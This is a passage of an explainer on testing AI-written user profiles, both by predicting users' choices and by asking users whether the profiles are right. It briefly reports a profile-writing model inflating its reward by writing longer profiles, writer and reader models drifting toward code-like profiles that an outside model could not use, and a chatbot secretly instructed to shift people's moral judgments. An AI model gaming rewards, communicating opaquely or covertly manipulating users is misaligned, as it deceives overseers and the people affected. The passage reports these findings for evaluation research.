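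Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with people's choices and cannot show how people made them. One principle they tested favours whichever reply "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97% of comparisons in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and in both it matched people's choices a little over 57% of the time. Hardly anybody would give that as a reason for liking a reply. Longer replies may tend to contain more of what people were looking for. An assistant that took the principle literally would pad its answers and might lose the quality that people had been choosing.

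### Some choices are poor evidence of a preference

The prediction test treats each held-out choice as the correct answer about what Maya prefers. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the human ratings behind today's language models shouldn't be treated this way. Decades of survey research have shown that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

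The researchers looked for cases in which one person had rated very similar material more than once. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%). One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100, the maximum harm score, and a reworded version at 0.

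In 44 of the PRISM cases, the text was identical both times. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four looked like task mistakes, such as careless reading, and one looked like a genuine opinion that had not yet settled. These proportions describe only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that most ratings lack a real preference behind them.

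In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts 13.2 points lower for harm, on average, than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A model that had predicted every original verdict correctly would therefore be wrong about nearly one in five of the new ones.

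This doesn't establish that the new verdicts are right. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may account for part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters in this way would improve the models trained on their answers. They did find that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so inattention alone doesn't explain them.

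Random choices lower the highest score that one person's profile can reach, but an artefact of presentation can raise the score of a false profile. Suppose the assistant always lists political stories first, and Maya tends to tap whatever is at the top. The profile's sentence about political scandals will then predict her choices even if politics bores her. Showing her the same pairs again won't expose the problem, because she will tap the top story again and appear consistent. The tester has to swap the order of the stories in some of Maya's pairs and reword some of the headlines.

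Repeating a question also doesn't reveal whether people understand it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently for years. A profile built on their ratings might predict those ratings well but wrongly present someone's interpretation of a question as what they want from an assistant. Even people who understand a question and answer it consistently may not be glad of the choice they made.

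### Profiles trained for their predictive score

Developers can also use prediction scores to train the model that writes the profiles. Training then rewards whatever raises the score, whether or not it is true of the person, and the profile might even become a code that only the model writing it and the model predicting from it can interpret.

*End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes LangPTune, an early system of this kind trained on people's Amazon reviews. For each person, a model wrote two profiles from four films or books, and a recommender used each profile to rank other items. Training made the model more likely to write whichever profile led the recommender to rank the person's next item higher. The researchers also trained the recommender and, to keep the profiles readable, penalized the model for drifting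 too far from its earlier wording. With one of the two language models they tried, training more than doubled the main ranking score on films.

To check that the profiles still made sense after training, the study asked crowdworkers to read them and predict which of two films the person would watch next. The workers were right 58.9% of the time with trained profiles and 54.7% with untrained ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Training apparently did not make the profiles harder for strangers to use, although the workers did little better than guessing with either kind. The study did not ask the people described whether their profiles were accurate.

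*LettinGo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) dropped the fixed profile format that earlier systems imposed. Several models wrote ten profiles each for every user, and a profile counted as good if it led another model to predict correctly whether the user liked, disliked or felt neutral about an item. Training on these labels raised accuracy from 59.1% to 70.4% on Amazon books, from 64.9% to 70.4% on Yelp businesses and from 50.9% to 53.0% on films.

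The sample profiles are readable. One describes a film viewer as "a romantic at heart", and one for a Yelp user lists favourite cuisines and predicts which new businesses the user will like. But a profile could get its "good" label from a single lucky prediction, and the label applied to the whole text, so it did not show which sentences had helped. The phrase "a romantic at heart" may help a model pick films and still be wrong about the viewer, because liking romantic dramas is weak evidence that someone is a romantic.

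Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the language of their trained profiles more systematically in *POPI*. About 99.8% of the tokens were among the 50,000 most common English words, and they found no strings of gibberish. On a dataset of explanations for readers with different levels of education, training also cut the average profile from 536 tokens to 53, without any explicit reward for brevity. They suggest the profiles probably shrank because only content that helped predict preferences was rewarded.

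A 53-token profile is easier for a person to check, but this kind of training removes statements that don't improve the score, whether they are true or false. It would probably remove Maya's sentence about long investigative reports, even though she says it is true and may want the assistant to act on it.

Training can also make profiles longer. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at LinkedIn rewarded a model for writing profiles that helped another model predict which jobs people would apply for. The profile-writing model learned to inflate its reward by writing longer profiles, until the researchers added a length penalty that held them to about 150 tokens.

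The clearest example of something like a private code comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared two ways of training. In one, they trained the profile writer with the reader model fixed, then trained the reader. In the other, they alternated between training the writer and the reader, and the profiles grew from about 223 tokens to 2,048. With their trained readers, the two kinds of profile predicted almost equally well, at 80.2% and 79.4%. The researchers then gave both kinds to the original, untrained reader. Its replies beat unpersonalised ones 52.5% of the time with the shorter profiles, but only 17.0% of the time with the longer ones. The researchers used small models and ran each method only once, but the result is a good reason to test any trained profile on a reader that wasn't part of the training.

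### What fresh and varied choices can show

Prediction is still a useful test despite these problems. Language models can write fluent, plausible descriptions of anyone, but fluency alone won't help a reader model predict what Maya opens next month any better than a stranger's profile would.

Testing a profile on varied choices makes it harder for the profile to score well for the wrong reasons. "Likes brevity" and "dislikes hedging" predict Maya's choices equally well only while the shorter summary is always the more direct one. Once the assistant also offers her blunt long reads, cautious headlines and podcasts, a rule that only happened to match her earlier choices will start to make wrong predictions.

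*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, shows how much a single kind of test can miss. The researchers trained a model to summarise people's past activity, and rewarded it only for short summaries that helped another model predict the next activity. They then tested the summaries on 19 combinations of task and dataset not used in training, such as guessing a person's favourite genre or predicting purchases in another product category. The model's summaries beat those written without this training on 16 of the 19. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned a model directly to predict the next activity. It reached 94% accuracy on that task and scored zero on the others.

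The gains on unfamiliar tasks suggest that the summaries captured something general about people's tastes, but individual sentences in them could still be wrong. Wu and colleagues had another language model compare the summaries for factual accuracy, and predictions of users' ages became worse after training.

Testing profiles with several reader models is a similar safeguard. Chen and colleagues gave the profiles from their fixed-reader method to eight models not used in training. On the explanations dataset, replies written with these profiles beat unpersonalised ones 70.8% of the time on average, compared with 55.8% for untrained summaries. On role-play conversations, the trained profiles' average win rate was only 52.6%, and it fell below 50% for three of the eight models, so the profiles did not help every reader.

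Maya's tester could therefore keep part of the budget for unfamiliar choices, such as stories from outlets she has never used, evening reading as well as the morning commute, and summaries that vary length and hedging separately. If her profile still predicts well, with the order of stories randomised and two different reader models, any rival explanation must make the same predictions in all those situations. An assistant that only has to choose her news might do equally well with the profile or the rival. But Maya's reasons could still differ from the ones in the profile, and the difference might affect her choices only in a situation the tester did not include. She may be able to point out the difference as soon as she reads the profile.

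## How to ask a person whether a profile is right

Maya can read her profile in under a minute, but her verdict depends on whether she judges the whole text or each claim, whether the tester asks what is true or what she wants, whether she can see the chats behind each sentence, and whether she can answer anything besides yes or no.

### Rate the whole text or each claim

A single rating of the whole text is quick and is enough to compare two ways of writing profiles across many people, but it doesn't show which sentence to fix. Rating each claim separately does, provided each claim covers only one point. Maya's sentence about sources contains three claims: she trusts articles that link to documents, she trusts articles that link to data, and she distrusts articles that rely on unnamed sources. Her six sentences split into twelve such claims. She should still read the whole text at the end,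 because she may notice a contradiction between two claims only when she sees them together.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had people review profiles claim by claim. They built MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports for scientists. From papers the user picks, it writes a profile made up of single-sentence claims about what the user knows, how they do research, how they write, whom they write for and what positions they hold. When the user asks a question, the tool proposes "actions" based partly on the profile, such as adding a section on metrics. It then writes a report that follows the actions the user approves.

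In 90-minute sessions, 21 computer science researchers used the tool while thinking aloud. They spent about half the time on their profiles, where they could edit or switch off any claim. The sessions produced 1,044 judgments across profiles, actions and reports, and 73% were satisfactory. One member of the team read every judgment and classified the reasons for dissatisfaction. Four faults accounted for about 70% of the profile claims that participants disliked.

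| Fault | Share of disliked profile claims | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong domain terms | 27.6% | The terms or details did not fit the person's field. |
| Overclaiming | 17.9% | Something true of some papers became a general claim about the person. |
| Field conventions passed off as personal traits | 12.8% | The claim described what nearly everyone in the field does, such as listing a paper's contributions. |
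| False contrasts | 12.2% | The claim said the person was one thing and not another, when they were the other. |

Maya's football sentence is an overclaim, because one question doesn't show a lasting interest. The model that wrote the MyScholarQA profiles was told to leave out field conventions, but evidently didn't always do so. It was also told to explain how each researcher differed from most others, which may have encouraged the false contrasts.

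An automatic check had shown little sign of these problems. In profiles of synthetic users, a language model judge found that 97.1% of the chosen profile writer's claims were consistent with the papers they cited. But a claim can match the papers it cites and still misdescribe the person, particularly when the person picked those papers for another reason.

### Why a model could not answer for the person

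Interviews are slow, but in one test language models were poor at predicting what people would say about their profiles. Balepur and colleagues gave four models the same material that participants had seen, along with six worked examples, and asked whether the participant had been satisfied. None did significantly better than always guessing "satisfied", which would have been right about two-thirds of the time because the test sets contained two liked items for every disliked one. Giving the models fewer examples or a simpler question didn't help.

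The researchers acknowledge that a better prompt or a model trained on real verdicts might succeed. Newer models might too, but a tester would need verdicts from real people to find out.

Automatic judges can also disagree sharply with each other. In one test in *HabitusMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, a user who enjoys jasmine tea mentioned buying some as a birthday present for their sister. All ten resulting memories recorded that the tea was for the sister. One model judged nine of them correct, and another judged only one correct.

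### Ask what is true and what the person wants applied

Maya can accept a claim as a description or as an instruction, so the tester should ask two questions: "Is this true of you?" and "Do you want the assistant to use this when it chooses your news?"

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often people consider an inference about them accurate but not worth knowing. They ran the chat histories of 18 regular ChatGPT users through a tool that draws inferences about a person. The users rated 215 inferences separately for accuracy, usefulness and comfort, on five-point scales. They considered 166 of the inferences (77.2%) accurate, but thought 23 of those (13.9%) were not worth the system knowing. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. The tool had picked half of the inferences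 as especially sensitive, so the share of accurate inferences not worth knowing may be lower in an ordinary profile.

The second question also has to specify who will use the claim and for what. Participants' comfort averaged 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, but 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that take actions for the user. If Maya lets the assistant use her interest in housing to choose stories, that doesn't mean she agrees to let an estate agent use it to choose advertisements.

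People may also approve a claim without foreseeing its effects. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference for short answers can lead a model to drop critical information without telling the user, even when the user stated the preference. Models with such a preference in memory could also pick an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. Someone who agrees that they like short answers might still want to see a safety warning. The tester can therefore show Maya a few results with and without a claim before asking whether she wants it applied.

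Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, asked people to judge both their profiles and the replies based on them. Their system scored the communication styles of 20 employees at one organisation, using 90 days of each person's meeting transcripts and work chats. Participants reviewed the scores, then ranked unlabelled replies that a model had written on their behalf for ten workplace scenarios. Replies based on the inferred profile came first in 42.5% of the rankings, compared with 32.5% for replies that used no personal information and 25.0% for replies based on people's own ratings of themselves.

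The inferred-profile replies also drew on excerpts from the person's real messages, which may explain part of their lead. People did not like replies based on their self-ratings significantly more than impersonal ones (the difference was not statistically significant), even though the self-ratings were their own descriptions of themselves. Agreeing with a description is therefore weak evidence that someone will like what a system does with it.

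### Show the evidence or hide it

The participants in that study rated themselves on 92 statements before seeing the system's scores. They then saw both sets of ratings side by side, with excerpts from their own conversations to support the system's ratings. The researchers classified 411 of these reviews and describe the counts as approximate.

| What the participant decided | Reviews |
|---|---|
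| Agreed with the system from the start | 141 |
| Kept their own rating and rejected the system's | 142 |
| Settled on something in between | 42 |
| Adopted the system's rating | 31 |
| Reached no clear decision | 55 |

People moved towards the system's rating in 73 reviews, or about 18%. Some were probably correcting a mistake. One participant had said that they seldom made other people laugh, and then saw examples of themselves doing so. Others may have deferred to the system because it seemed thorough. The study included no false scores with convincing excerpts, so it can't distinguish correction from deference.

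People who see the evidence behind a claim can also explain why the claim is wrong. One participant who had hosted meetings found other people's remarks attributed to them. Another said that the "worry" in their messages came from managing project risks. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, the system treated a detail from a job description as a fact about the participant who had pasted it in. If Maya sees that the claim that she loves football is based on one question about one match, she will remember her nephew.

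The tester can get both kinds of answer by asking Maya twice, first with the evidence hidden and then with it visible, and keeping both answers. The first shows whether she recognises herself in the claim, and the second is more useful for correcting the profile. Since a model will have picked excerpts that support its claim, the second round should also include any that count against it. Shang and colleagues recommend making a search for such excerpts part of the review.

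### Allow edits, deletions and "only sometimes"

A profile says that Maya enjoys long investigative reports, but she enjoys them on Sundays and not on the train. If she can only answer yes or no, a yes may lead the assistant to send her one on the train, and a no may mean that she never sees a long report again. If she can answer "only sometimes" and is then asked when, the assistant gets a rule it can use.

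*HabitusMem* includes a separate field for the conditions under which a preference applies, because a preference can remain valid without applying to the current situation. In its tests, the version with extra fields recorded both the condition and the user's later retraction in all ten relevant memories. A matched version that wrote plain text marked no retractions.

A numerical scale is a poor substitute for this option. One participant in the ASPECT study talked a lot in meetings but wasn't comfortable doing so, and settled on 4 out of 5 for talkativeness. The score left out both the setting and the discomfort, so an agent using it would not know when to talk less.

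When someone deletes a claim, the tester should ask why. The claim may be false, out of date, too private, or true but unwanted. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish between correcting a wrong inference and restricting the use of a correct one. If Maya deletes the claim about political scandals and the tester records a factual error, the profile will look less accurate than it is.

An edit counts as a rejection of the original claim only if it changes the meaning. In the MyScholarQA sessions, people wanted only the tone or style changed in 5.8% of the profile claims they disliked. If the meaning changes, the tester should treat the new wording as a new claim. Maya has endorsed it by writing it, but nobody knows yet whether it predicts anything.

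### Ask what is missing

Maya could accept all twelve claims even if the profile omitted what matters most to her. In the MyScholarQA study, 8.3% of the disliked profile claims were true of the person's papers but were about something the person didn't care about. Such claims leave less room for important ones in a profile of fixed length.

Joko (2026), in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, describes a procedure that checks for omissions. Crowd workers wrote conversations about recipes or films, expressing their own preferences. After each conversation, GPT-4 listed the preferences it had found. The workers then confirmed each one and checked that the list included everything they had disclosed. The resulting dataset has 11,215 preferences from 1,406 conversations.

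This check finds preferences that the model overlooked in the transcripts, but not those that never came up. Suppose Maya wanted to know who had signed the housing scheme's contracts because she lives in one of the blocks it covers. She never told the assistant where she lives, so the transcripts can't reveal her reason.

Before showing a person her profile, the tester can ask her to list the five things a news assistant most needs to know about her. If the profile contains two of them, it covers 40% of her list, even if she accepts every claim in it. Asking her afterwards is less reliable, because the profile may lead her to think only about the subjects it mentions.

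### Compare the verdict with a control

People often accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone, so an acceptance rate needs a comparison, just as a prediction score needs a baseline. The 77.2% accuracy figure from Monteiro and colleagues has no such comparison, and neither do the verdicts on MyScholarQA's profiles.

One control is someone else's profile. The tester shows Maya her own profile and her neighbour's without saying whose they are, and asks the same questions about both. If she rates her own profile 6 out of 7 and her neighbour's 5, most of her approval doesn't depend on the profile being about her. As in the prediction test, the comparison is harder and more informative when the other person has similar interests.

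An opposite profile reverses the person's preferences. Yun and colleagues included one, an "anti-persona", among the AI personas that participants rated. This control identifies people who aren't reading carefully or who agree with everything, but it is easy to pass. Maya would reject a profile that says she avoids local politics and never looks at documents, but she might still accept the profile of any serious news reader in her city.

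The tester can also ask Maya to pick her own profile from a set of four, where the other three describe strangers. She can't succeed at this by agreeing with everything. But she has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, so a single pick is weak evidence, and the tester needs many people or several rounds with different strangers' profiles. The profiles should also be similar in length and tone, because otherwise she may choose the most flattering one.

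Yun and colleagues used a related format, asking participants to choose between two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own survey answers and the other on an AI's reading of their chats. Fifteen of the 20 participants chose the survey chart. Because both charts described the person choosing, the result shows which description people preferred but not whether they could tell either one from a stranger's.

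For individual claims, the best control is to mix in made-up ones. Psychologists have long used this method to study people who exaggerate their knowledge. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, asked people to rate their familiarity with 150 names, events, books and other items, 30 of which did not exist. They could then measure how well a person told real items from invented ones separately from how readily that person claimed familiarity in general. The measure of overclaiming remained valid when people knew that the list contained invented items, so Maya's tester can tell her in advance that some of the claims are made up.

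### Maya's real claims and decoys

The tester writes twelve decoys in the same style as the real claims, such as "Maya follows news about local schools" and "Maya prefers interviews to opinion columns". The decoys have to be plausible, because Maya would reject "Maya collects antique tractors" even if she tended to agree with whatever she was asked. The tester checks that nothing in the September transcripts supports the decoys, then shuffles them with the twelve real claims and asks Maya whether each of the 24 is true of her.

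| | Maya accepts | Maya rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **12 real claims** | 10 | 2 |
| **12 decoys** | 6 | 6 |

She rejects the claims about football and about distrusting unnamed sources, and accepts the other ten real claims, or 83%. That rate is weaker support for the profile than it seems, because she also accepts half of the claims that the tester invented and may have accepted some of the real ones just as uncritically.

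A rough calculation shows how many. Let *a* be the share of real claims she accepts, *d* the share of decoys she accepts, and *t* the share of real claims that are true. Suppose she accepts every true claim and accepts false ones as often as she accepts decoys. Then:

> a = t + (1 − t) × d
>
> t = (a − d) / (1 − d)

With *a* at 0.83 and *d* at 0.50, *t* is 0.67, so about 8 of the 12 real claims are true. On this estimate, Maya rejected two of the four false claims and accepted the other two. The same 83% acceptance rate would give a different estimate if she had accepted more or fewer of the decoys.

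| Decoys accepted | Real claims accepted | Estimated number of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 9.8 |
| 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 |
| 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0 |

In the last row, her answers give no evidence for the profile, because she accepts invented claims as readily as real ones. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that every claim is false.

The calculation assumes the decoys are false, but the tester doesn't know everything about Maya, and she may in fact follow news about local schools. Each decoy that is true makes the estimate too low. Once she has finished, the tester should reveal the decoys and ask again about the six she accepted. Any she can support with an example may belong in the profile, although she might defend an answer just because she has already given it.

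Combining the two rates into one figure can mislead, because the result depends on the share of decoys in the test. Maya accepted 10 real claims and rejected 6 decoys, so she was "correct" on 16 of 24, or 67%. *Deceptively simple*, an article on lie detection, explains that when a test contains more true statements than false ones, people who tend to answer "true" score higher without being any better at telling the two apart. If the tester had used only two decoys and Maya had accepted one, she would have been correct on 11 of 14, or 79%, with the same acceptance rates.

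A report should give the acceptance rates for both real claims and decoys (invented claims), with counts: "Maya accepted 10 of 12 real claims (83%) and 6 of 12 decoys (50%)." Paulhus and colleagues summarise accuracy with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each rate into a position on the normal curve and subtracts the decoy value from the real-claim value. It is zero when someone accepts real and invented items equally often. Maya's d′ is 0.97 − 0 = 0.97.

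With so few claims, even the difference between the two rates is uncertain. If Maya were equally likely to accept real claims and decoys, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 19% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The tester can add claims or, as in the prediction test, pool many people's results.

### Collect the held-out choices first

Reading the profile may change what Maya chooses next. After reading that she prefers long investigative reports, she might open more of them to live up to the description, which would make the profile seem more accurate than it was. The sentence about political scandals might also embarrass her into no longer opening those stories, which would make an accurate claim look false.

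An experiment on persuasion gives some reason to think that such effects could last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The researchers collected new ratings straight afterwards, and again from 47 of the participants 14 to 16 days later.

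| What the chatbot tried to do | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ratings stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make ratings more lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both shifts were still present at the follow-up, and ratings after neutral conversations did not change significantly. The follow-up ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

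This study tested persuasion by a chatbot that argued for a particular view, whereas a profile only describes someone. Rating an immoral act is also very different from choosing a news story. The ASPECT reviews are closer to Maya's situation, because people changed their ratings of themselves after reading what a system had inferred, but nobody measured whether they later behaved differently. Neither study shows that reading a profile changes later choices, but together they make it unsafe to assume that it doesn't, or that a two-week gap would remove any effect.

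Maya's tester can avoid the problem by collecting all the held-out choices before showing her the profile. The repeated choices that measure her consistency should also come first. Since the profile describes her in September and she may not read it until November or later, the tester should ask whether each claim was true in September and whether it is true now.

If a product shows people their profiles all the time, the tester can pick half of a group of new users at random and delay showing them their profiles until they have made enough choices. If profiles predict choices better for the users who could see them from the start than for those who had to wait, reading the profiles has probably brought people's behaviour closer to the description.

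## How far a person's agreement can be trusted

Decoys show how readily Maya agrees with claims about herself, but they can't fill gaps in her self-knowledge. If she is wrong about why she picks one story over another, she will sincerely give the wrong reason, however carefully the tester asks. Psychologists were studying such mistakes long before language models existed, and they have also found that people know more about their own choices than the most famous experiments suggest.

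### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving 39 students a personality test. A week later, he handed each of them a sketch that supposedly summed up their results. Every student got the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch captured their personality on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3.

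Psychologists call this the Forer effect. The students read, for example, that they were sometimes sociable and at other times reserved. That is true of nearly everyone, so the students who accepted it were right. Their mistake was to conclude that the test had revealed something about them. A tester who takes Maya's approval as proof that the assistant has learned something about her would be making the same mistake.

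Suppose Maya's profile contained the sentence "Maya is curious about the world but can't always read as much as she would like." She would probably accept it, but it wouldn't help in choosing between two stories. Students in Forer's experiment rated a generic text highly, but none of them received an accurate, individual sketch, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have scored higher.

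### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Many claims in a profile are partly explanations. "Maya trusts articles that link to documents" implies that the documents are why she trusts them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't tell what has influenced them. In their best-known experiment, people compared four pairs of stockings without knowing they were identical. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, as Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). They cited the quality of the stockings, and nobody gave position as a reason.

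Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, dispute what this shows. People usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and switched whenever the new pair seemed no worse, they would always end up with the rightmost pair, because the stockings were identical. They would then be truthful in saying they chose on quality, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of comparison. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

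The same could be true of Maya if she reads down the list and taps the first story that interests her. Her explanation that she opened it because it was about the council would be true but incomplete, because she would have opened a different story if the assistant had reversed the list.

Nisbett and Wilson also claimed that people explain their own behaviour no better than an outside observer could. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people's own reports predicted their behaviour better than observers' guesses did.

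### Choices that people did not make

Wu tested whether people notice when someone misreports a choice they have just made. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better chatbot reply in 20 pairs. On some trials, a second page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged.

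This is called choice blindness. The justifications were too mixed to conclude that people simply invent reasons for whatever they are shown.

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the reply they had chosen | 18 (9.0%) |
| Described features of the reply they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Described features of the swapped reply | 42 (21.0%) |
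| Gave vague praise that would fit either reply | 71 (35.5%) |

In one of the 42 cases, a participant had picked a reply explaining that "morning star" refers to the planet Venus. The page then showed them the rival reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and they praised it as "specific and accurate". But justifications based on the original choice were more common than those based on the swapped one. Participants who justified their original choice apparently still remembered something of what they had liked, even though they did not object to the swap.

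Some participants may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Nine who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. An online worker has little reason to object, and someone clicking through a profile in an app may not have much more. Some apparent agreement in an endorsement test may therefore be reluctance to complain.

Wu's experiment tested single choices between unfamiliar texts, not whole profiles. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing preferences only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close calls. The page also hid the other reply, so participants couldn't compare the two. Maya, by contrast, can draw on years of experience when she reads that she follows housing policy. Earlier experiments that Wu cites suggest that this kind of personal stake helps people notice swaps. People noticed 13% of swaps when choosing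 between photographs of faces, and more, but still no more than half (33% to 50%), when the experimenters had reversed their answers to moral and political questions.

The result applies more directly to the evidence attached to a claim. If the assistant tells Maya that it inferred her love of long reports partly because she opened one on 14 September, when she actually opened the summary, she may well not notice the mistake. The tester should check these details against the log instead of relying on her to catch them. Such mistakes can also last. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices moved towards the swapped face, and their voting intentions towards the reversed political answers.

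### Twenty people judge an AI's account of their values

The month-long chatbot study by Yun and colleagues comes closer to testing whether people endorse a profile. Its 20 participants, aged 23 on average, each sent about 159 messages to a chatbot that was instructed to chat like a good friend. The instructions did not mention values. Participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature.

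A model then answered five questions on each participant's behalf. Two were the same for everyone, one about the duties of the wealthy and one about community versus individual freedom. The other three were ones the participant said they would use to vet a new friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" For each question, participants saw four unlabelled answers and rated how much each one sounded like them, from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the ratings to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 6 as 100%.

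| What the model based its answer on | Average "like me" score |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
| The participant's questionnaire | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 35% |

The 51% means that the random answers' average rating was about the midpoint of the scale, not that half of them were right. Some participants said they gave these answers middling scores because the answers were "nice" or general enough to fit any set of values. This looks like a mild form of the Forer effect, but participants could still tell these answers from ones based on their own chats, which they rated about one and a quarter points higher on the six-point scale.

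The gap between the chats and the questionnaire is only about a fifth of a point, which is too small to mean much with 20 people. The chat-based answers also had an advantage in that they could include the participant's phrasing and details of their life, which have little to do with values. One woman said mentions of national parks and a fear of heights made an answer "feel personal". Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their scale mixed style with substance, so an answer could score well if it matched someone's tone but got their position wrong.

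One participant gave top marks both to an answer based on his chats and to one based on the opposite values, and said the two did not contradict each other. If Maya can accept both "prefers depth" and "prefers brevity", her approval of either one gives the assistant very little help in choosing which story to offer her.

A person's own statement is not a perfect standard either. The AI also filled in the questionnaire on each participant's behalf, and five of the 20 preferred the resulting chart of their values to the one from their own answers. They may have been right. One realised she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that the AI had given bolder answers for her.

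The most worrying case came when participants read the AI's reasons for its answers. On a questionnaire item about the importance of one's country being secure and stable, one participant had answered 5 out of 6. The AI answered 2 on his behalf, explaining in his voice that it was not something he really thought about. Its only basis was that he had never brought the subject up. After reading the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

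The participant may have ticked 5 without much thought, so his change of mind doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. But the evidence that changed it was very weak, because most people have no reason to discuss national security in a month of friendly chat. Yun and colleagues describe this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment, and report that several other participants noticed it too.

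Participants did not always defer to the AI. It rated one man low on wanting wealth partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab, and he laughed at the connection. Inferences from what a person never mentioned may have been harder to resist because they gave participants no specific evidence to dispute. If Maya's profile says that she has no interest in health news because she never asked for any, she may start to believe it. The profile should label claims based only on what she hasn't said, or the system should leave them out and ask her.

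### People can recognise how they decide

Another line of research gives more reason to trust people. Researchers ask someone to judge many invented cases, such as job offers that vary in salary, location and hours, and then use a statistical model to estimate how much weight the person gave to each attribute. These weights are the person's "policy", and researchers can check whether the person knows them.

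Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992) built on their 1989 study. Across the two studies, people judged job offers and possible room-mates, then tried to find their own judgment policies in a set. They succeeded far more often than chance, even though many could not accurately state the weights in those policies when asked directly. Recognising a description of oneself seems to be easier than producing one, which is encouraging for an endorsement test, since Maya only has to recognise her profile.

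Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, ran a similar test on 32 British family doctors. The doctors had judged whether to prescribe drugs to invented patients, each described by 12 or 13 facts such as age, cholesterol level and smoking. About ten months later, Harries showed each doctor 12 bar charts, each depicting a policy, and asked them to pick the three most likely to be their own. One chart showed the doctor's own policy, so three random picks would include it a quarter of the time.

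| Decision | Found the policy estimated from their judgments | Found the policy they had stated |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drugs | 17 of 30 (57%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Migraine prevention | 12 of 30 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The doctors beat chance on both decisions, so the study supports Reilly and Doherty, but at a much more modest level. Nearly half failed to identify their own cholesterol policy in three guesses, and only seven put it first. The published version, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), emphasises that the doctors were also no better at recognising what they had said than what they had done.

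Ten months is a long time to remember a set of weights. Harries also points out that success depends on the alternatives. The doctors had described their migraine policies more accurately than their cholesterol policies, yet found the migraine policies harder to pick out, probably because doctors largely agree about migraine. A doctor might also find the right chart by spotting one unusual bar. If Maya picks her profile out of a set of four, she may have recognised the sentence about housing and paid little attention to the rest.

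In a separate task, Harries hid each fact about a patient until the doctor chose to uncover it, and so could record which facts the doctors looked at. For the 19 doctors whose policies had stayed stable, the importance they said they gave to each fact correlated 0.65 with how often they looked at it, but only 0.46 with how much it influenced their decisions. The doctors may have known what they paid attention to better than they knew what influenced their decisions. Maya could similarly be right that she always checks who signed a contract, but wrong that this affects which stories she opens.

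### How well people report what they weigh

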